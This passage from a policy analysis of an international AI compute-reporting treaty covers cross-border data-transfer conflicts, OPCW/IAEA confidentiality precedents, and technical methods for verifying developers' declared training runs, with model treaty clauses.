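| 2 | Cloud provider's chip-hours for each customer | Customers' privacy, a weak claim for billing records | Asking only for what the provider already measures |
| 3 | Total compute of a training run | Speech, if the model is never for sale | A high threshold, with details due after the run |
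| 4 | Division of compute by use | Speech, if the company must apply contested labels | Plain categories |
| 5 | Detailed training record | Taking of trade secrets; search without a warrant | Inspection on site, under a warrant, with no copies sent abroad |
| 6 | Company's opinion of how dangerous its model is | Speech, probably under strict scrutiny | Asking for test results instead |
| 7 | Customers' decrypted data | Unreasonable search; forced writing of code | A warrant for one named customer |

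## Sending company records to a foreign or international body

A company that has to send even the safest records in that ranking abroad can face legal trouble, because one country's reporting order may conflict with another country's secrecy law, as happened to the banks under FATCA.

### Laws that stop records at the border

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes it as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign orders. A developer in Shanghai might therefore need approval before giving the US Commerce Department the logs of a large training run. Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the law doesn't name the authority that gives approval.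 Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine at 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. A company that breaks the rules on "core data", a broad category that includes data related to national security or the national economy, can be fined another 10 million yuan and lose its business licence.

It is unclear whether Article 36 covers compute reports. The Commerce Department enforces export law, so it probably counts as a law-enforcement body, but an international secretariat that only collects forms probably doesn't. Most companies would probably be reluctant to send reports while the question is unsettled.

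China's state-secrets law is harder to plan around, because officials decide what counts as secret. They can classify information about science, technology and the national economy, and nobody may send a state secret abroad without approval. If a Chinese developer trained a model for a ministry, the government could treat even the number of chips used as secret.

American export rules restrict not only goods but also the "technology" needed to develop or produce controlled items such as advanced chips. Showing this technology to a visiting Chinese inspector in California counts as exporting it to China. A total of chip-hours isn't technology in this sense, but the design of a computing cluster might be, and a training record could reveal a good deal about that design. In January 2025 BIS also put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control, though it said that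 May that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

Since 1980 France has forbidden companies to hand over commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings. The EU's blocking regulation wouldn't apply, because it only forbids complying with certain American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. But under the EU's Data Act, a cloud provider with a data centre in Ireland must prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data that it holds in the EU if the transfer would conflict with European law. A customer could also sue the provider for revealing a trade secret.

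### Removing the conflict

An agreement can remove these conflicts by expressly authorising the reports. The French ban does not apply where a treaty provides otherwise, so ratification would lift it for these reports. The Data Act allows a cloud provider to obey a foreign order based on an international agreement. The EU's trade-secrets directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU or national law requires it, so the duty to report has to be in EU or national law.

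Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, takes this to mean a company needs approval only where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. But the sentence that binds companies contains no such exception. The State Council could settle this by giving a standing approval in the regulation implementing the agreement.

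Sending reports through the national authority avoids most of the problem. The Shanghai developer would file with a Chinese office rather than a foreign body, as Chinese chemical plants already do when they report to the OPCW. But the office could change the figures before passing them on. A digital signature from the company would reveal any alteration, although the government could tell the company to sign false figures.

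The natural remedy under American export rules is an exemption. BIS already has a standing licence exception that lets exporters supply the IAEA for safeguards work and the OPCW for inspections without applying for a licence each time. BIS could extend this exception to a compute inspectorate. The extension should cover only the inspectorate itself, so that a staff member who passed controlled technology to his own government would still be breaking the law.

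### How the chemical and nuclear inspectorates keep secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. The government that supplies a document chooses its classification. OPCW (2017) defines three classification levels by how much damage a leak would do. The last column below is a guess at where compute records would belong.

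| Level | Damage from a leak | Chemical example | Likely compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a country or company | Routine confidential letters | A country's yearly total of chip-hours |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports | One run's size, dates and sites |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Customer lists, settings of a production process | Code, data identifiers, saved copies of the model |

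Each post at the OPCW has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and a government gets 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see files about its territory. The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant. The same step would do little to hide an AI developer's identity, since only a few companies could have carried out a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the location would usually reveal which one.

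The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely gives its members each other's annual declarations, and each member must protect them according to their classification. If a compute agreement that included China copied this practice, the Chinese government would receive American developers' declarations.

The IAEA shares less, because its standard safeguards agreement bars it from passing what it learns to other countries, except for what its Board of Governors needs to know. The United States and China sit on that board. A government can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on the government's premises, so that no copy goes to the agency. The IAEA's rules are the better model for a compute agreement, because the member governments most interested in a company's secrets would be those of its competitors.

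A company that lost a secret through the OPCW would struggle to get compensation from it. Under the annex, the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff. The Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation, but the annex doesn't give companies a right to bring a case. The promise of compensation in the American implementing law is therefore important.

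National authorities can also leak company records. In *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, a paper for a Beijing seminar, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) advise governments to mark confidential business information, regulate how officials handle it, and punish wrongful disclosure.

### Leaks at the OPCW

The OPCW's best-documented confidentiality breach concerned its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, not a company's secrets. In May 2019 a website published an engineering assessment of two cylinders found in the town. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which drew on interviews with 29 people, concludes that two former inspectors broke the secrecy rules.

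One inspector hired university professors to help with the assessment, although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained files classified as Highly Protected. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The other inspector continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators couldn't establish who had sent the document to the website.

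This is the OPCW's account of a bitter dispute, and the inspectors' defenders regard them as whistleblowers who doubted the official finding. In response, the OPCW announced more training, annual written commitments from staff and a review of its rules, all of which depend on employees following the rules. For files as valuable as a leading model, it would be safer not to give the inspectorate a copy.

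Member governments may be a greater danger to confidential records than staff. Al-Bab's blog post *Denying the Obvious* recounts that Russian agents tried to hack into the OPCW's wifi and that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted at a news conference from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Russia was a member of the OPCW at the time. In 2012 hackers also took experts' contact details from an old IAEA server and published them.

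### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

Companies' fears for their secrets contributed to the failure of an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no verification system, and the protocol, which governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001, would have added declarations, visits to plants and investigations of suspected violations.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) reports that PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, and the Federation of American Scientists both supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to plants that nobody suspected. The Federation considered these visits essential, while PhRMA thought they weren't worth the risk to the industry's secrets and reputation.

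PhRMA and the scientists both wanted "managed access", under which visitors negotiate with their hosts over what they may see. If the hosts refuse to show something, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' question in another way. Both groups also wanted American law to let plant managers, instead of government officials, make these decisions.

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol and any possible revision of it. According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), visits would put business secrets at risk because even a plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market. He added that companies using their right to hide things could attract unfounded suspicion. Both points apply to compute, since others could infer something about a developer's plans from its chip total, and a developer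 that kept inspectors away from its code might look guilty.

Most of Mahley's argument was about other problems. He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant, that they changed often, and that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible wouldn't yield useful information. He also worried about demands to abolish export controls, the effect on American biodefence work, and whether the Senate would approve the text. The Arms Control Association reported that the US review found 37 problems with the draft.

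Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the talks would have failed anyway. In his account, Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities of germs that would have protected its own suspected weapons work. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted a panel that could overrule a country's refusal to export sensitive equipment. Western governments disagreed about how closely to follow the chemical convention, and the talks worked by consensus, so any participant could block a text.

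Ward was not neutral. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, rejected Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion as Bush's. Still, the drug industry had accepted two of the protocol's three main elements, so concern about protecting its secrets probably contributed to the US rejection of the protocol but did not decide it.

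Mahley's objection about the number of sites is much weaker for compute. He thought inspections suited chemical weapons because the relevant plants were few and recognisable, and data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips are also few and recognisable. The dispute over export controls would be just as difficult, since China could demand access to American chips in return for its reports. Secrecy rules might be easier to agree on. In 2001 one delegation dismissed commercial secrets as the concern of a few advanced countries and wanted the protocol to leave them out, but the United States and China both have AI companies to protect.

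### Records that name people

A declaration of chip-hours names nobody, but a training record can identify the engineers who started each job, and the logs of customers' requests can contain their conversations. If this information leaves the EU, the conditions in Opinion 1/15 are a good guide. This is the ruling that stopped the EU's draft agreement on sending passenger data to Canada. The court accepted that airlines could send data on every passenger, but found the terms too loose. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017) lists the changes it required, several of which bear on compute:

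- The agreement has to specify clearly which data go abroad. A clause asking for "other relevant information" about a run would be too vague.
- Data about health, religion, political opinions or trade-union membership need an especially strong justification. Customers' conversations are full of such details, so they should stay at home.
- After passengers enter Canada, officials may use their data only because of new circumstances, and normally only after a court or independent body has approved. An investigator who wanted to identify an engineer would need similar approval.
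- Canada may not keep every passenger's data after departure, but it may keep data on people who objectively appear to pose a risk. A receiving body should likewise delete engineers' names once it has cleared a run.
- Canada may pass data to another country only if the EU has an equivalent agreement with that country or the Commission has approved its data protection.
- Passengers must be told when officials use their data during or after their stay, and an independent authority must supervise the system.

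The condition on passing data to other countries would be the hardest to meet, because the Commission has not approved China's data protection. China's personal information law also restricts transfers. Article 41, which Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information* reproduces, requires approval before anyone gives personal information to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies.

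It would be simpler for the company to replace the names in its records with codes and keep the key. An inspector may need to know that the same person started two computing jobs, but will rarely need to know who that person was.

### Four designs for one training run

There are four basic ways to report a run, which differ in how much information leaves the country. The table applies them to the invented developer's 90-day run. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of a file that lets people check later whether it has changed.

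| Part of the record | Full records | Totals only | Commitments only | Secured room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and run number | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| 216 million chip-hours; 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Sent | Sent | Fingerprint sent | Read on site |
| 100,000 chips, their type and sites; dates | Sent | Sent | Fingerprint sent | Read on site |
| Code and data identifiers | Sent | Kept at home | Fingerprint sent | Read on site |
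| Saved copies of the model | Sent | Kept at home | Fingerprint sent | Examined on site |
| Names of staff | Sent | Kept at home | Fingerprint sent | Read on site, as codes |

**Full records** let the verifier study everything at its own pace and repeat parts of the computation. They also include the model itself, which cost $432 million to train. With 10^12 parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each saved copy is 2 terabytes, so 90 daily copies come to 180 terabytes. The verifier would have to guard every leading developer's records against the intelligence services of its own member states. Developers would also have a strong reason to leave things out of the records.

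**Totals** of each company's compute fit on one page. The verifier can compare them with cloud bills and chip sales, but can't tell from them whether 216 million chip-hours trained one model or two. Governments could reveal even less by sending only a national total, but then the verifier couldn't check any company's figure against its suppliers' reports. A national total also doesn't always hide companies' figures, because in a country with only two large developers, each can subtract its own compute from the total to find the other's.

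With **commitments**, a company submits a fingerprint of a file instead of the file itself. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character string from a file of any size. The verifier learns almost nothing about the run from that string, so it needs a legal right to see the file later. A company could still submit a fingerprint of a false log. It could also claim that it had lost the file, so the treaty should treat a missing file as a violation.

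A careless commitment can reveal the contents of a short file. If a file contained only the number of chip-hours, rounded to the nearest thousand and known to be under a billion, it would have only a million possible values. A laptop could compute the fingerprint of each in seconds and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and showing that number only to inspectors.

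**A secured room** lets inspectors see everything but take away only a conclusion, such as whether the record supports the declaration. As precedents, the IAEA can read design information on site, and the OPCW leaves sensitive papers locked up at the plant. The computers in the room are a harder problem, because inspectors can't trust a machine that only the host has examined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, but lists building them among the remaining tasks.

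Inspectors reading the records in the room could check only samples, because reading 180 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes 50 hours, about twice the normal length of an inspection at the Ohio chemical plant. They would have no documents to show anyone who later disputed their finding. The host also takes a risk, because inspectors can memorise a short list of training settings.

It is probably best to send the totals with a fingerprint of the full record, and to use the secured room when the figures are inconsistent. For the 90-day run, the receiving body would get the fields listed in the model clause for developers, plus a 64-character fingerprint.

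### Clauses on secrecy

These provisions continue the model clauses for developers and intermediaries.

12. **Lawful reporting.** Companies shall file with their national authority, which shall forward each declaration unchanged. Each party's law shall permit these reports and inspections despite any other rule on secrecy, data transfer or export control.
13. **What stays at home.** The declaration shall include a commitment to the training record. The record shall remain with the developer, and inspectors may read it only in a secured room.
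14. **Access.** Only staff of the receiving body who need a company's declaration for their work may see it. Other parties shall receive yearly totals for each country and a notice of any declaration that the receiving body can't confirm.
15. **Leaks.** Each party shall make it a crime for its nationals to disclose a company's records without permission. The parties shall pay into a fund that compensates companies for leaks by the receiving body.

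The fund would give companies more than the OPCW's annex does, though it could hardly cover the loss of a leading model. The limit on access in paragraph 14 would be the hardest to agree on, because American officials would want to see the Chinese declarations for themselves, and China would then insist on seeing the American ones. If the two governments exchanged declarations without an international body, the limit couldn't work, because each government would receive the other's declarations directly. Each would then have to assume that anything in a declaration could reach the other country's developers.

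## Checking that reported records are true

For the invented developer's 90-day run, the receiving body would hold a page of totals and a 64-character fingerprint. The developer claims 216 million chip-hours and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the full record is in a building in California. A verifier has to check the claim without removing the record.

A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which drew on 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review, describes two ways a developer could cheat. The developer could lie about a declared job, for instance by saying that a cluster spent March training one model when it trained another, or it could leave a job out of its records. The verifier therefore has to establish that the declared work happened as described, and that it accounts for nearly all the time on the chips the verifier knows about. Hidden data centres are a separate problem,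 which calls for methods such as intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so its chance of being caught is roughly the chance that this check catches it. Checks that no runs were left out are usually weaker than checks on the runs that were reported. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the greater difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges. One good record can show that a run took place, but it cannot show that there were no others.

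| Method | What a passed check shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Document audit | The log agrees with bills, machine records and staff | Whether someone forged all of them |
| Commitments | The records haven't changed since the developer handed over the fingerprints | Whether they were true to begin with |
| Partial re-execution | The declared code and data produce the declared model | Whether the chips also did something else |
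| Security features in chips | What ran on each chip | Whether someone has broken the security |
| Network taps | Traffic between machines fits the declared job | What happened inside each server |
| Power and other sensors | How hard the chips worked | Exactly what they worked on |

### Auditing the documents

An auditor can test whether log entries are true by picking some at random and asking for the cloud bill, the cluster's own scheduling record and an interview with the employee who started the job. To test whether the log leaves anything out, the auditor can pick a chip and an hour and ask which entry covers it.

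Auditors with enough access could check the records without any new technology. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies, and checking a compute log would be a fairly modest addition to that work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee. It also suggests a way to spare them the hardest judgements. A company required to spend some share of its compute on safety research could also be required to publish the code and results, so the auditor would only need to check that it had published them, not decide what counts as safety.

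METR's review of Anthropic shows that a leading developer will let outsiders see internal data and question staff, though METR was measuring the speed of development and didn't audit chip-hours. The error in a document audit is hard to quantify because it depends on how many people are willing to lie and how well they do it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement, but they note that forgery is harder when staff can safely report it.

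### Fingerprints first, questions afterwards

Commitments make records harder to forge by fixing them early. Suppose the invented developer saves its model every hour. It would compute a fingerprint of each saved copy, the code, and the list of data used that hour, and hand over the fingerprints the same day. Over 90 days, that makes 2,160 sets of 64-character strings, which would fit in a file smaller than most photographs.

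The verifier needs to hold the fingerprints before it announces which hours it wants to see. Otherwise, the developer could alter the records for those hours. Once the verifier has the fingerprints, it could detect any edit. A developer could still commit to a false log, but it would have to invent the log hour by hour during the run and keep it consistent with saved copies of the model that it hadn't yet made.

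Software companies use the same kind of fingerprint every day to detect altered files, so this part of the system is ready. Testing what the files contain is harder.

### Repeating part of the run

Training is a chain of small steps, each of which starts from the model that the previous step produced. A verifier who has a saved copy, the code and the right slice of data can therefore repeat any stretch and see whether it arrives at the next saved copy. For the invented run, the check would go like this:

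1. The verifier, already holding the fingerprints, picks some of the 2,160 hours at random.
2. The developer loads the saved copies, code and data for those hours onto a trusted cluster.
3. The cluster recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that these are the files the developer committed to.
4. It repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. Only a "match" or "no match" leaves the room.

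Baker and colleagues divide responsibility for the cluster's security between the verifier and the developer. The verifier provides and guards the chips, so it knows they compute correctly. The developer controls how data can leave, including through cables, storage devices and possibly radio waves. Blocking radio waves may require a metal enclosure around the room.

How many hours should the verifier pick? If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that a single random check misses is 0.95, and the chance that 60 checks all miss is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 60 checks find at least one false segment with probability

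1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The chance of finding a false segment depends heavily on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only 1% are false, 60 checks find one just 45% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. In the hypothetical run, 5% of the segments is 108 hours on 100,000 chips, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. The calculation also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of finding one with 60 checks when 5% are false falls from 95% to 91%.

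Repeating one hour of training takes 100,000 chip-hours, so 60 checks would take 6 million, or $12 million at the assumed price. That is under 3% of the run's cost, but a trusted cluster of 5,000 chips would need 50 days to finish the checks. If the developer saved the model every ten minutes instead of every hour, each check would cover a shorter segment, and the total time would fall to about eight days. The developer would then have to keep nearly 13,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model, which would take up 26,000 terabytes instead of 4,300.

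Researchers proposed this kind of check in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", and others have since found that a developer can sometimes produce saved copies that pass without having done the training. Further tests can catch the known tricks, but Baker and colleagues list better tests of this kind among the open research problems, so a match is good evidence but not proof. Re-execution also doesn't reveal idle chips or side projects.

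### Why two honest runs differ

Step 4 sounds simpler than it is, because repeating a training run on the same data doesn't usually give exactly the same model.

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. The developer can record those choices and reuse them. The rest comes from rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel finish their parts in a slightly different order each time, and different models of chip split up the same sum differently.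 These small differences build up over many steps.

A verifier that reruns a segment of training may not get exactly the reported result. It can accept a result that is close enough, and keep segments short so that differences have little time to grow, but a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest run also leaves some room for a dishonest one. It can also require the developer to run software that fixes the order of operations, which usually slows training. This looks more manageable for inference, and one view in the online discussion of verification is that developers can make inference fully repeatable.

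The strictest remedy makes training results match exactly across different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (NeurIPS 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates at a higher precision than the final model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded values close to a boundary. An auditor who repeats the training using this record gets the same model. The method worked on three types of Nvidia chip for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The hypothetical model has about 8,500 times as many parameters, and nobody appears to have published a demonstration near that size.

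Chinese inspectors might not trust a check run on an American chip when the work being checked is an American company's, and would prefer to repeat the training segment on a chip of their own. That protects them against tampered hardware, but it makes the original result harder to reproduce, since results match most easily on the same kind of chip. Before the first check, an agreement would have to settle whether protection from tampering or reproducibility matters more, and how much difference between results to allow. A verifier who changed that tolerance afterwards would appear to be changing the verdict.

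### Security features in chips

Many AI chips already have security features that could make them keep their own log. With secure boot, a chip runs only system software that an approved party has signed. Confidential Computing, which cloud customers already use to hide data from their provider, can also let one agreed program read the data and attach a digital signature to its result. Lawfare explains how this would work between the United States and China. One side would run agreed code on its private data, and the other would see only the result but could be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

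Baker and colleagues outline how a chip could certify a training run. The developer labels each job as training or inference and says where in memory the model and the data will be. The system software compares those labels with what the job actually does. Training, for example, has a recognisable pattern because chips repeatedly combine the changes they calculate for the model. The chip then issues a signed certificate that links the finished model to its code and data, and adds one to a protected counter. If the developer hands over fewer certificates than the counter shows, some are missing.

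This method could leave the smallest error of all the technical methods, since it examines the computation directly instead of inferring it from outside. But it depends completely on the chip's security, and chip security has a poor record. Researchers working alone with little money have broken security features made by leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

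This problem is worse in an agreement between rivals, because the chip's designer may be on the other side. A laboratory can check that a chip matches its published design by stripping it layer by layer and scanning each layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory can only check a sample.

Trials so far have been among parties that mostly trust each other. The UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model. The pilot aimed to protect each side's information, which is much easier than stopping a government from deceiving inspectors when the chip is on its own territory.

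*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested a way to monitor chip use without any trusted features. The researchers gave a chip tasks that normally take a predictable time. One multiplies large matrices, which is most of what AI training consists of, and another tests whether certain data is in the chip's own memory. The answer comes late if a hidden job is keeping the chip busy or the data is somewhere else. The delays revealed patterns of use, and the method needs no help from the chip's maker. But it gives only statistical evidence that a chip is busy, and it can't identify the job.

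### Tapping the network

A tap is a device that copies some of the data that chips constantly exchange during a large run. A tap between individual chips would capture the most. But these links carry terabytes a second over proprietary hardware, often packaged with the chip, so installing taps there would mean redesigning some of the industry's most advanced equipment. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and use more open standards, but a tap there misses anything that happens inside a server.

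Even the slower link produces too much to store. One tap running for the whole 90 days would collect about 778,000 terabytes. The verifier has to sample, and MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how it could do so without holding any of the developer's data:

1. The tap computes fingerprints of the traffic as it passes and signs them.
2. The verifier receives the signed fingerprints, and the data stays with the developer.
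3. Later, the verifier picks random samples.
4. A computer with no connection to the outside checks whether the declared job would have produced that traffic.

This design is attractive because the two sides need to agree on very little hardware. The security depends on small, simple devices that compute fingerprints, compare them and control what information gets out. The two sides don't both have to trust the powerful chips that repeat the work. MIRI's paper also treats seals and hardware keys as extra protection, so that breaking one doesn't defeat the system.

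A tap on encrypted traffic reveals nothing unless the developer shares a key. An accurate system might need a tap for every AI chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions, although one per server or rack would be enough if the parties accepted a larger error. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the software to analyse their data as unfinished work. In 2024, a funder gave $4.1 million for research on a related design, roughly 1% of what the invented run cost.

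### Counting every chip-hour

Power meters, temperature probes and electromagnetic sensors can't read data, which makes them easier for a company to accept, and technicians could add them to existing machines. Their main use is in compute accounting, where a verifier adds up the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done. Chips suit this accounting better than electricity, which every building uses for many things, or code, which is easy to hide.

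The invented cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the developer declares 200 million. The remaining 16 million, at 40% utilisation, could supply

16,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than twice the EU's threshold, in a gap of only 7.4%. The gap might have an innocent explanation. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's compute, 7% is idle. Power meters can help check this, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. If they show that the chips were off or idle for 16 million hours, the gap is explained.

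Checking is harder when the chips were busy and the developer says the main run needed all 216 million hours. Training at 37% utilisation for 216 million hours does about the same amount of work as training at 40% for 200 million. To tell the two apart, the verifier must know how efficiently that job should run on those chips, to within about three percentage points. The sensors are meant to detect several signs, including declared work that seems unnecessarily slow or uses too much power. But Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable efficiency, and the corresponding power draw, as an unsolved problem.

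How much accounting error an agreement can tolerate depends on its threshold. On this cluster, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3.2% of the capacity in 90 days, so accounting would have to be very precise to rule one out. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32%, so less precise accounting would be enough. This is a serious argument for a higher threshold.

Small omissions can also add up. A developer might hide part of a run among declared jobs and the rest in undeclared ones, keeping each part below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as applying half of the overall limit to each kind of check. The rules must also define what counts as idle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes more generally that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes.

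### The audit Dean and Larsen propose

The disclosure that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 relies on the company's own log, which a third-party auditor would verify. They argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, and they discuss at least seven ways to do so.

Dean and Larsen worry about two of these evasions partly because neither requires an outright lie. A company can have capabilities work done on someone else's chips, or it can classify the work as something else. They would have each company state explicitly that it does neither. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about outside suppliers, and would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An auditor could then check invoices for purchases of data. Dean and Larsen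 also mention a conspiracy inside the company that its leaders know nothing about, which a signed statement would not help against.

With additional measures, they argue, the error could be held to about 6% even when companies try hard to cheat, though no one appears to have tested this estimate by auditing a real company. If it means 6% of all the compute a company uses, the invented developer could hide 53 million chip-hours a year, enough for 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over seven times the EU's threshold and about three-quarters of the 10^26 in the model clause. A company with about 130,000 such chips could hide a full run of 10^26 FLOP. An audit of this quality would therefore be good enough for the largest runs at a company the size of the invented developer, but the same 6% would hide larger runs as companies bought more chips.

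Their figure is still a useful target. An auditor who reported a 6% error and honestly described the unresolved discrepancies would know far more than any government does now.

### A joint paper by American and Chinese researchers

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve authors, several of them Chinese. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, look at how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three approaches they consider complementary:

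- **Oversight-based verification.** Of the methods above, document audits fit best here, because people with access judge the evidence.
- **Proof-based verification.** Commitments and re-execution seem to belong here. So would zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but they are hard to scale up to training large models, and MIRI's design keeps them as a fallback in case they mature.
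- **Infrastructure-based verification.** Chip features, taps and sensors become part of the data centre.

The grouping of methods is approximate, since re-execution also needs secured machines. The paper notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and calls for more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept. It also discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust, which is probably its most practical subject. It would be hard to get a power meter designed only by an American laboratory into a Chinese data centre, however good the meter was.

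### What could start now

A first agreement could rely on audits, suppliers' bills, ordinary power readings and commitments. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, it is possible today or in the near future to verify how much compute a developer uses, how it divides compute between training and inference, and roughly where the chips are. Those are most of the facts that developers would have to report under the model clauses.

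Re-execution could follow a pilot, perhaps on a model a few months old to reduce the developer's risk. Baker and colleagues propose moving from pilots to tests by expert attackers, such as an international competition, and only then to manufacturing. Taps, finer sensors and dependable chip certificates belong to the later stages. The Oxford Martin School's summary of its verification study reaches a similar conclusion. One workable scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for private computation, neither of which exists yet.

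More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May 2026 on evidence about how developers train and use AI (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). But they don't know which claims governments will want to check. Amodo asks companies and governments for guidance on this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, since some tools work for many rules and others for a single claim. Amodo develops such tools and has an interest in the answer, but the request is reasonable because a treaty that requires companies to report only chip-hours needs much less engineering than one that restricts which model a company may run.

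### The case against relying on these checks

Nobody has tested most of these methods against a determined opponent. Ordinary computer security relies on someone in the chain being honest, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. In a treaty between rivals, a government could direct all of them to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues say it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

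False alarms may be a bigger danger than missed violations. If an honest segment failed re-execution 1% of the time because of rounding, about 45% of honest runs would fail at least one of 60 checks and come under suspicion. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a reason not to escalate on ambiguous technical signs. It recommends testing to find the typical false alarms and their causes before anyone uses the system, and agreeing beforehand on a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice.

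*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would use AI agents as inspectors to look for forbidden activity. One commenter expects so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the verifier to disregard the real one. An agreement limited to chip-hours avoids part of this problem, because a count is much less open to interpretation than an activity. But a count doesn't show what the chips produced, and its accuracy depends on how well the verifier knows where the chips are.

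The hardest objection to answer is that verification becomes less effective over time. A fixed percentage of error is enough to hide a more capable model each year, for the same reasons that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Baker and colleagues accept that this applies to taps and sensors, which they think best suit the early years of an agreement. They hope that more precise methods will replace these tools, or that societies will get better at coping with capable AI.

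Imperfect checking can still be useful for an agreement that only requires disclosure. A company that breaks a promise to slow down gains months of progress, while one that hides a number gains only some privacy, so it has less reason to risk cheating. A system that catches most large lies might therefore be good enough for a disclosure agreement, though it would be a weak basis for a ban.

### Clauses on checking

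These provisions continue the model clauses. Paragraph 18 sets the limit at half of the 70 million chip-hours that trigger a declaration, to leave a buffer. That is 4% of what the invented developer's 100,000 chips can do in a year, so Dean and Larsen's 6% wouldn't meet the limit.

16. **Commitments during the run.** For each covered run, the developer shall save the model at least every hour and send the receiving body, every day, commitments to the saved copies, the code and the lists of data.
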